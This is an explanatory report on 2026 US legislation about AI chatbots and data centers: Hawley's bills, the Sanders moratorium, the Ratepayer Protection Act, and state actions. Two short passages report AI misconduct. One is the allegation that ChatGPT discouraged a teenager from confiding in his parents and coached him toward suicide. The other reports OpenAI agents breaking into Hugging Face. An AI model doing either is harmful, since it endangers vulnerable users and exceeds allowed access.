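The GUARD Act would ban AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, for anyone under 18. Companies would have to verify users' ages, and every chatbot would have to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. A company would face criminal penalties if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026).

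Hawley's main evidence for the bill is testimony from parents. The best-known case is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who began using ChatGPT for homework, confided in it over several months and then killed himself. His parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from telling them he was struggling and coached him toward suicide. Hawley also cites a leaked Meta document that permitted "sensual" conversations between its chatbots and minors.

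The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22-0 on April 30, 2026. eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* (2026) confirms the count, which Hawley gives in his op-ed. He told Fox News that the industry had run a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign" against the bill. By June he was complaining of pressure to keep it from a full Senate vote, and it apparently still hadn't received one by December.

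Civil liberties and privacy groups called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Melugin objected to age verification itself. A company can't identify children without checking adults too, so almost everyone who wanted to use a chatbot would have to hand over personal information, which hackers could steal. She also thought the requirement probably violated the First Amendment and that parents were better placed to protect their children. The bill asks for "privacy-preserving" verification, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. That could limit what companies store, but adults would still have to prove their age.

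Melugin argued that companies already have good reasons to behave responsibly. Hawley himself told Compact that one major AI company had voluntarily blocked minors from its chatbots. But it did so after his subcommittee held a hearing on the subject, so the example supports his case at least as well as hers.

The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. Someone harmed by a chatbot could sue its developer over a defective design or a missing warning, as a driver can sue the maker of a faulty car. Courts would judge harm after it occurred, so officials wouldn't have to predict where the technology is going. The bill bears on a question Hawley asked experts at a Senate hearing, "who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" He had opened an investigation of OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies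 in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

A related measure that Hawley wrote with Durbin had a better chance of passing in 2026. It would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on November 17 that senators had put it in a package of amendments to the annual defense bill. The day before, Hawley and Durbin had introduced another bill to stop platforms from forcing such cases into private arbitration. Without it, families might win the right to sue but find they had signed it away in the terms of service. Both measures cover online platforms generally, so they would do little about most of what Hawley says is wrong with AI.

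The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to the government control that Melugin fears. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to put them through a Department of Energy testing program before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. In his 2025 speech, Hawley said the government should inspect all such systems to understand what the companies planned to build.

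The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue a company that trained AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without permission. Hawley told the 2025 conference that AI models had already consumed enough copyrighted works to fill the Library of Congress 22 times. The Blaze quoted him telling the authors in the audience that all of their works "have already been taken."

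Hawley puts job loss first among the dangers of AI, but his bill on it is the mildest of the seven. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor the number of workers they lay off because of AI. Better data would help, since the existing evidence is mixed. But each company would decide for itself whether AI had caused a layoff, and might prefer to attribute it to weak business.

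The No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act would stop major technology companies from receiving special tax breaks when they build in low-income communities, according to a Washington Examiner article reprinted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. The bill appears to target opportunity zones, a federal program that reduces capital gains taxes for investors in designated poor areas.

### How the GRID Act would separate data centers from the grid

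Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or GRID Act, on February 11, 2026. It would apply to private data centers that need at least 20 megawatts of power, a threshold low enough to include every hyperscale project. Data centers run by or for federal agencies would mostly be exempt. The rules described here come from the bill's text, and the dates below assume that it became law on January 1, 2027.

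1. From June 30, 2027, 180 days after enactment, a new data center would have to get all its energy from sources separate from the electric grid. This includes backup power. A data center that was under construction but not yet operating would count as new.
2. A data center already running on grid power could stay connected until January 1, 2037, if it held a Zero Rate Effect Certificate. The operator would have to renew the certificate every year.
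3. Before issuing a certificate, the energy secretary would study the data center's effect on other customers' electricity rates, including its share of demand at peak hours and of the cost of new lines. Households' rates would take priority over those of other customers.
4. If the data center did raise rates, the operator could still qualify by paying "Rate Effect Credits" that canceled out the increase.
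5. After January 1, 2037, certificates would no longer be enough, and the older data centers would have to leave the grid too.

Suppose the secretary finds that a data center adds $2 a month to the bills of 100,000 households. The operator could offset that with $2.4 million a year in credits. If the operator ran the data center without a certificate, it would owe at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, so any operator would rather give the credits.

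The $2 is hard to work out because electricity rates also rise with fuel prices, aging equipment and protection against fires and storms, as Dietrich (2026) pointed out in *Mandated off-grid power could derail cloud expansion*. Dietrich, who works for the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, worried that the prospect of revenue would tempt officials to find increases that weren't there. A secretary who favored the industry could just as easily overlook real ones.

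Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, thought the bill would do what its sponsors wanted. He told Axios, in *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026), that the bill's merit was its simplicity. If a utility can't connect new data centers, it can't pass their costs on to anyone else.

But the rule would also exclude data centers that did no harm to other customers. A large customer that pays more than it costs to serve can lower everyone else's rates by covering part of the grid's fixed costs. The GRID Act would still exclude it, and in 2037 would disconnect data centers that had never raised anyone's bill. Dietrich preferred to make large users pay the full cost of the plants and lines they need, as some states already did.

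He also expected the bill to slow construction and waste money. A data center lasts 10 to 20 years and a power plant 30 to 50 or more, so a plant with a single customer could outlast the need for it. About a third of announced American data center projects already planned to generate power off the grid, so it can be done, but those developers chose to do it, and some others may not be able to afford it. Joseph Hoefer, of the Washington lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that uncertainty about power would quickly make financing harder to get and weaken the country's competitiveness.

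Craig Lawrence, an energy investor, doubted that the law would survive in court, since states regulate utilities. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have expected this challenge. Their bill opens with findings that data centers and their power sources substantially affect interstate commerce, which the Constitution allows Congress to regulate.

The bill omits some protections its supporters might expect. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026), from Hawley's office, promises "no increase in consumer utility prices", but the certificates concern only electricity rates. If hundreds of data centers burned gas in their own plants, gas bills could rise. Hawley's op-ed says companies must safeguard local water by law, but the bill requires only disclosure. Separate power plants can also provoke opposition, as the gas turbines planned for Oracle's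 campus in New Mexico did.

The disclosure rules could matter in a town like Festus, where residents complained of secrecy. Companies would have to publish their expected electricity and water use, their land purchases for data centers, and any related deals with local governments. Even Dietrich, who opposed the bill, took it as a sign that operators could no longer use nondisclosure agreements to hide such information. But the land rule would apply only after a company had acquired the site, which may be too late for residents who want to stop a project.

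In February, Hawley told E&E News that the bill would make permanent a promise Trump had just announced, in which technology companies agreed to pay for their own energy. The bill goes further than the promise, which would let a company stay on the grid as long as it paid for its energy. The bill had gone to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which hadn't held a hearing on it by the end of February. A spokesperson for John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said there were no imminent plans to bring data center bills forward. Blumenthal expected technology companies to praise the idea in public and work against it in private.

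### The call for a moratorium

On November 11, 2026, eight days after elections that cost Republicans their Senate majority, Hawley posted a list of things for them to do in their last six weeks in control. The list included defunding Planned Parenthood, a moratorium on data centers, and suspending the gas tax. His spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that Hawley wanted a federal moratorium until Congress passed "a bill of rights" that guaranteed no rate increases.

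This went well beyond what he had said earlier in the year. In February he told Compact it would be "tremendous" if companies signed binding commitments on electricity rates without a law. Asked about a moratorium at an event in March, he predicted that without guarantees on electricity bills and water, residents would start refusing all data centers, according to St. Joseph Post's *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium* (2026). In June he was asking for binding legal requirements. All of these positions, and the GRID Act, would let a company keep building if it met his conditions, whereas a moratorium would make even a company that supplied its own power wait for Congress.

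Hawley's condition is narrower than the one set by Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose bill would pause construction while Congress regulates AI. His moratorium would end once ratepayers had their guarantee, even if Congress had done nothing about jobs, children or water. The GRID Act would probably satisfy the condition, so the moratorium looks like a way to pressure Congress to pass it. That seems unlikely to work, since a Congress that won't vote on the guarantee is unlikely to halt construction.

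Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek he agreed with Hawley that companies shouldn't keep the benefits of data centers while other customers pay for the infrastructure. But he called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response," and warned that senators who want to hold developers accountable won't necessarily vote to stop construction. He preferred charging developers for the extra power plants and lines they require.

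### His record before the backlash

Hawley's record on technology companies in general makes it unlikely that he is following the polls, though the suspicion is reasonable because Axios called him a potential presidential contender for 2028. He was behind the law that banned TikTok on government devices, according to *josh hawley*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick, Szoka and Bode. In 2023 he and Blumenthal proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop the most advanced AI. In the summer of 2025 he opposed an attempt, supported by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, to stop states from regulating AI. That July he introduced the bill on training data, and in August he began investigating Meta's chatbots. He wasn't waiting for a majority to agree with him, since in April 2025 fewer than half of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good.

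He turned to data centers later. His 2025 speech mentioned them only as places where people who had lost their jobs might sweep the floors. By then local opponents had blocked or delayed dozens of projects. The following month he wrote to the head of Ameren, a Missouri utility, about rising rates. Cindy O'Laughlin, the Republican leader of the Missouri Senate, called his concerns "misleading," and he replied that he would not stop asking questions, according to Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Doubles Down on Data Center Concerns in Response to State Legislator* (2025). Quarreling with a powerful Republican in his own state had some political drawbacks, and he did it months before the polls of March 2026.

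The suspicion of opportunism is most plausible for the moratorium. Hawley had passed up a chance to endorse one in March, when polls already showed widespread opposition to local data centers, and he called for one just after his party lost an election. The timing also fits what he had been telling Republicans since the winter, that voters would punish them for doing nothing about electricity bills.

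## Congress and President Trump

By early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed any law in response to the backlash. Some members wanted to stop data center construction, and others wanted to make data centers pay for the power plants and power lines they need. Nearly the whole House voted for a milder bill, which would only have told states to consider making data centers pay. President Trump supported that bill and wanted construction to continue.

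| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main effect | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Stops construction until Congress regulates AI | Committees in both chambers |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Evans, Castor | Tells states to consider charging data centers for grid upgrades | Senate, three votes short |
| Senator Heinrich's alternative | Heinrich | Makes large customers pay for the grid infrastructure they need | Senate, after a Republican objected |
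| House AI framework | Bipartisan group | Overrides state AI laws for three years | Proposed in June, not passed |

### What the moratorium bill would stop

Senator Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced his moratorium bill on March 25. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on June 24. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers more than the pause on new data centers that its supporters usually describe. After enactment, no construction or upgrading of an AI data center could "commence or proceed," so a developer would have to stop work on a half-finished building. A data center already running could continue, but its owner couldn't upgrade it, which might rule out replacing old chips with faster ones.

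The bill would apply to any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase it doesn't define. It would also apply to sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, as AI chips often require. A 30-megawatt data center that kept bank records on ordinary air-cooled servers could go ahead, but a 5-megawatt one that ran a popular chatbot probably couldn't. Connected sites under common ownership would count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the size limit by splitting up a project.

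The pause would end only when Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and that ensured all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth.
- New data centers don't raise utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
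- Affected communities can approve or reject a data center.
- Data centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

Congress could write a subsidy ban or a local veto into law fairly easily. It's much harder to see how any law could ensure that AI displaces no workers, or that a hyperscale data center adds nothing to climate change. Taken literally, some of the conditions might never be met, but a later Congress could repeal the moratorium even if none of them had been. The conditions are better understood as what the sponsors would demand in exchange for letting construction resume.

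Enforcement looks weak for such a sweeping ban. The energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines for violations, unlike Hawley's GRID Act. Until January 2029, enforcement would also fall to an energy secretary chosen by Trump, who opposes the policy.

### Who supported a pause

Sanders called for a national data center moratorium in December 2025, citing AI's effects on employment and children's development. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reported that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. He later turned the proposal into a bill, but *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS, described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. In late April, Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026)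 still listed no Senate cosponsors.

The House version began with nine cosponsors, listed in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office. On the same day, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told a subcommittee that Congress should take the "political groundswell seriously with a data center moratorium." Siegel (2026), in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, described him as the most powerful Democrat with jurisdiction over energy to support a moratorium.

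Few of his colleagues followed. A week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) wrote in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the approach seemed to remain "radioactive" despite concern in both parties. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, did not rule out a pause but said it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment."

LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, and shows the bill still in committee. With Ocasio-Cortez, it has 15 supporters in the 435-seat House. Pallone isn't among them, even though he endorsed a moratorium on the day she introduced hers. Counting cosponsors therefore understates support for some kind of pause, since a member can want to stop construction without accepting every condition in the Sanders bill.

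After the November elections, the bill's supporters tried again. On November 17, the advocacy group Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference outside the Capitol, where members and members-elect urged Congress to pass the bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) identified four of them: Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Chellie Pingree of Maine, and two incoming members, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. The bill still had only a few supporters, but some were about to have much more power. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most bills reach the House floor, and Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department.

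According to Newsweek, Sanders wrote after the election that a majority of Americans wanted a moratorium and said, "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver." Gallup and Quinnipiac asked people about a data center in their own area. Their polls don't establish majority support for a moratorium, because someone can object to a data center nearby without wanting to stop construction nationwide.

Newsweek described several senators who stopped short of supporting a national moratorium. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire." Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called for a statewide moratorium in August. Hawley was an exception in his party when he called in November for a national moratorium.

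### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The House Energy and Commerce Committee chose a narrower approach. Its Ratepayer Protection Act, from Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, would amend a 1978 law that requires state utility regulators to consider certain federal standards. The bill would add a standard under which data centers pay for the grid upgrades they make necessary. Regulators would have to start considering the standard within one year of enactment and decide within two, but they could reject it.

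The original version of the bill applied to any customer with high peak demand. The committee then narrowed it to data centers (Davidson, *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, 2026). The American Iron and Steel Institute, whose members run mills that use a lot of electricity, dropped its objections. The committee approved the bill 52-0 on July 21 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, 2026). Pallone also supported it, but he said the committee's data center bills were only "a good start" and didn't go far enough to make technology companies pay for the demand they create (quoted in CREFC, *House Committee Advances Data Center Energy Bill*).

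The full House passed the bill 417-3 on September 16. The three opponents were the Democrats Summer Lee, Delia Ramirez and Rashida Tlaib (Roll Call, *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House*, 2026). Tlaib was the only one of the moratorium bill's 15 House supporters to vote no. Both lead sponsors of the ratepayer bill and many of its Republican cosponsors were in close races.

The next day, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican who was also in a close race, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the energy committee, objected because the standard would be voluntary. He offered his own bill, which would require large customers to finance the infrastructure they need in return for reliable transmission service. Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, blocked that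 bill. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) describes the exchange.

On September 30, Republicans needed 60 votes to begin debate on the House bill and got 57. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless," while John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of denying Republicans a win in an election year. According to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026), four Democrats voted to proceed: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Warnock. Warnock voted to take up the weak federal bill even though he wanted to stop construction throughout Georgia.

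Schumer was right about the bill's limited effect. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reported that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way as states adopted special rates for large customers. Allison Clements, a former member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, told Roll Call that the bill usefully expressed support for what states and towns were doing but would have less direct effect. Thune's suspicion was reasonable too. Almost every House Democrat had just voted for the bill when most Senate Democrats blocked it five weeks before the election. Democrats may have worried that a popular but weak law would make it harder to pass a mandatory one later.

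The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could act without Congress. In June it ordered six regional grid operators to propose changes in how they connect very large customers, after the Energy Department asked it in October 2025 to act. Such rules can speed up connections or determine who pays for them, but they don't give a town more say over whether to accept a data center.

### Trump's support for construction

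Trump regards data centers as necessary for winning a race against China and often treats their unpopularity as a publicity problem, saying that they "need some PR help." But when he announced the companies' energy pledge in his February State of the Union address, he acknowledged that data centers' energy demand "could unfairly drive up" household bills. In an article from the Ohio House, Tristan Rader, a Cleveland-area Democrat, disagreed with most of the speech but liked the idea of holding data centers accountable.

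At a July event for the pledge, Trump told companies, "You have to convince your communities how great these things are," according to Raw Story's *Trump urges communities to ignore data center complaints* (2026). By late August he was warning the communities themselves. He said those that rejected data centers would end up "backwards and poor," and told them, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame." Herrington's *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up 'Backwards'* (2026) reported the remarks on August 31. A week earlier, TechRadar had contrasted Trump's warnings with harsher words about data centers from Governor Greg Abbott of Texas.

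His warning is partly right, because a town that rejects a data center also gives up tax revenue, sometimes a lot of it. But the town doesn't become poorer than it was. His argument also barely applies to people who live far from the site and get none of that revenue, but may still pay more for electricity.

Other Republicans had begun to retreat by September. *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) described weeks of debate among House Republicans about how to respond to the backlash. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, spoke in favor of the ratepayer bill on the House floor while praising data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown was attacking his opponent, Husted, for having supported data centers as lieutenant governor.

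The administration also shifted its position. Newsweek reported that Trump would have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have written parts of his voluntary pledge into law. He had already told companies to pay, and he was now willing to have the federal government urge states to make them do so. This was a limited retreat, because he still wanted the data centers built and would have let states decide whether to require the payments.

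### Preemption and the split with Bannon

Trump conceded less on state AI laws. Supporters of federal preemption argue that a company can't develop AI efficiently under 50 different sets of rules, and that a large state such as California can end up regulating the whole country. Opponents reply that preemption without strong federal rules would leave companies with hardly any regulation.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 a White House policy framework asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, to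 protect children, and to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills.

In June a bipartisan group in the House proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The Senate had already rejected a ten-year preemption. The House proposal would also have made some existing federal AI programs permanent. Congress hadn't passed it by early December.

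These efforts mostly concerned laws about AI models and chatbots. Trump's executive order called for legislation that would override state AI laws but exempt most state laws on data center infrastructure. A town like Festus could still have refused a data center if Congress had adopted the plan. Preemption would have mattered more to the people in the Quinnipiac poll who said government was doing too little to regulate AI, because their states couldn't have passed new rules if Congress didn't.

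It also divided Trump's supporters. Stephen Bannon, whose podcast has a large audience on the populist right, campaigned against preemption in 2025. That October he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at almost every mental task. Sanders's bill quotes the statement in its findings as evidence that experts want a pause.

Bannon and Sanders agree about little else, but both object to letting a few technology companies decide how far AI should go. The Ratepayer Protection Act might satisfy Republicans who are angry about their utility bills, but it doesn't address that objection. Trump has little room to compromise with Republicans who share it, because he wants America to build the most powerful AI as fast as possible.

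### Would a pause help or hurt?

Sanders's best argument is that a pause would give Congress time to write rules before companies make decisions that are hard to undo. For example, ratepayers could be left paying for a power plant that outlasts its data center, and a town can't easily get its farmland back. In his office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders said Congress was "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI.

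A moratorium would also give the companies a strong reason to accept a compromise, because delay would cost them money. At present they can keep building while Congress does nothing, so those that dislike the proposed rules benefit from delay.

But a pause would be useful only if Congress used the time to pass laws. In 2026 it couldn't agree on a bill that 417 House members had supported and that required almost nothing. The Sanders bill calls for laws on product safety, jobs, wealth, climate and labor, subjects on which the parties disagree far more. The pause could easily last for years while Congress argued about them.

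The main argument against a pause is that companies would build elsewhere and China would gain an advantage. Trump said China "could not be happier" with the American backlash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says communities that reject data centers*. Sanders's bill would address part of this problem by forbidding exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that meet all the bill's conditions, so the ban would cover close allies as well as China. The ban would make moving projects abroad harder for American companies, and would cut China off from any American chips it could still buy. But Chinese companies also make their own chips, and could keep building data centers with them while construction in the United States was paused.

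The bill's own findings suggest that this worry is serious. They cite Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as industry leaders open to slowing down, but both made their support depend on other countries slowing down too. The moratorium would begin whether or not any other country joined, so neither man's statement is an endorsement of it.

Husted used the China argument to support charging data centers for grid upgrades. He told the Senate that if people believe every data center will raise their bills, "communities will reject plans, construction will slow and China will gain ground." The growing number of blocked and delayed projects supports his argument. Given the big cloud providers' budgets, paying for grid upgrades is probably a smaller obstacle for them than opposition from one town after another. The fear of losing to China is therefore a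 good reason to oppose a national halt, but not to oppose making the companies pay.

### What the new Congress can change

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Pallone would probably lead Energy and Commerce, the committee that holds the House moratorium bill, and could at least give it a hearing. Heinrich is in a similar position on the Senate energy committee, so his mandatory bill has a much better chance of reaching the floor.

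Passing a law is harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and every bill needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

| Goal | House votes needed | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass most bills | 218 | 60 | 4 senators |
| Override a veto | 290 | 67 | 31 representatives and 11 senators |

The vote totals assume that every member votes. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but not all of them favored a moratorium before the election, so Sanders would first have to persuade many in his own caucus. Even if the bill passed, Trump would almost certainly veto it.

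A bill requiring data centers to pay their costs has better prospects. Hawley already supports a stricter rule, and Trump would find it awkward to veto a requirement he has urged companies to accept voluntarily. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favor light regulation that addresses the public's main concerns. Londono wants that outcome, but the arithmetic in Congress supports the prediction.

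Congressional investigations don't need Trump's approval. Lau and colleagues describe incoming chairs' plans to examine AI companies, data centers and the White House's ties to the industry. On election night, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts joked that someone would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Investigators could demand documents about electricity costs or confidential land deals, which might help residents fighting a project, but they can't order a developer to stop building it.

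Democrats will also be able to block any preemption bill they dislike, though some supported the three-year version in June. They can't easily undo Trump's executive order, so the Justice Department can keep suing states over their AI laws while he is president. Unless Congress passes a law that Trump will sign, state and local governments will still make most decisions about where companies can build data centers and who pays for their power.

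## Governors, state legislatures and candidates who changed sides

Building a large data center requires several decisions that states control. Towns and counties regulate land use, but they get that power from the state, which can restrict it. State agencies issue permits for water use and for the exhaust from backup generators. State commissions regulate the utilities that supply the power, and many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax.

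Ending a tax exemption can cost a developer much more than delaying a permit or a grid connection. In the earlier example of a $2 billion data center, a six-month delay cost the developer $17 million. If half of the $2 billion went on servers and other taxable equipment, Pennsylvania's 6 percent sales tax would cost $60 million, and the owner would pay it again whenever it replaced the servers. A utility commission can also raise the cost of a project by making the data center's owner pay for its new power lines.

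State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch. By late October one state, New York, had imposed a moratorium. At least 15 others were considering a moratorium or a ban, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026).

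| State | Measure | Data centers covered | Main effect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Bill LD 307 | More than 20 megawatts | No state or local approvals until November 2027 | Governor vetoed it in April |
| New York | Executive Order 62 | 50 megawatts or more | No new state environmental permits during a study | In force since July |
| Texas | Governor's directive | Projects seeking a grid connection | No approvals until an audit ends | Audit reportedly finished in November |
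| Pennsylvania | Executive Order 2026-05 | More than 25 megawatts | No state permits before local approval | In force since August |

### Maine's veto

Maine had only nine data centers when its legislature voted in April to keep out large new ones. The bill would have stopped towns, state agencies and quasi-independent state bodies from accepting applications for them, according to w.media's *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* (2026). Nearly every Democratic legislator supported the bill, but Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24.

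Mills's veto letter, quoted in the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, called a moratorium "appropriate" given what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. She said she would have signed the bill if legislators had exempted a single $550 million project in Jay, a town in her home county. Jay's paper mill accounted for about 22 percent of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023, and the town had worked for two years to put a data center in the empty buildings.

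Maine's legislature passed a statewide data center moratorium, but Governor Mills vetoed it. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, and Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters were well short of that. The legislature upheld the veto on April 29. Data Center Watch wrote that Maine "came within one House vote" of a statewide ban, but was describing the position at the end of March, before the bill passed.

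Mills did approve two milder measures. She signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs, and she created a 15-member advisory council on data centers by executive order. The council must send its recommendations to her and the legislature by January 29, 2027, according to the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*.

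### New York's pause

In May, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, told reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium." The legislature nevertheless passed a moratorium on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop certain permits for a year for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It would also require data centers to produce their own energy, some of it renewable.

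Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill that summer. On July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which requires the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a statewide study of the industry's effects on energy, water, air and noise. Hochul calls it a one-year moratorium, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026).

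DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes the order's large exemptions. The order doesn't apply to local permits, to state applications that were complete before July 14, or to facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A 40-megawatt data center can go ahead under the order but would have to wait under the legislature's bill. The order is stricter than the bill on projects already under construction. The bill would exempt them, but the order has no exemption for a developer that has broken ground and still needs a state permit.

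Hochul also wants data centers to pay more. State guidance suggests that local governments negotiate $1 million in benefits for each megawatt. Regulators must consider making data centers help pay for grid upgrades in advance and contribute to an insurance pool, which could protect other customers from paying for a data center's power lines if it closed.

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred the order to the bill, and its president called Hochul's position "pretty moderate." Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill and hadn't taken a position on it as of late October.

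### Abbott's audit

In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, announced a $40 billion investment by Google and called his state the "epicenter of AI development." Seven months later he asked the legislature to regulate the industry in 2027. He wanted data centers to pay for their own grid connections, recycle their cooling water and lose their sales tax exemptions, according to The Real Deal's *Abbott targets data centers with surprise push for statewide regulations* (2026).

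In an August 3 letter to the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, Abbott (2026) ordered an audit of the data centers seeking grid connections and told the regulators to approve no more until it was finished. Requests for connections had grown from about 410 gigawatts in April to about 474, and data centers made about 90 percent of the new requests. Each project had to disclose its tax breaks, owners, sources of power and water, and plans to limit noise and traffic. Abbott said the audit was necessary because some data centers hadn't answered an official survey on water and power. He later said that fewer than 10 percent of the companies had responded.

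The audit covered about 250 to 300 projects in the first group that ERCOT planned to study together, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*. Their combined demand was 200 gigawatts. News reports often gave the number of halted projects as 1,800, but that was ERCOT's entire queue, including some projects that weren't data centers.

ERCOT had already planned to check these projects. Its general counsel said Abbott's letter moved the checks "to the front of the line," and officials said the letter added some requirements. The directive didn't apply to data centers already operating or to projects that supplied all their own power. It still caused a delay, since ERCOT suspended its study of the first group of projects and expected to finish the audit in December. A project that failed the audit or didn't respond would lose its place in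 that group, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

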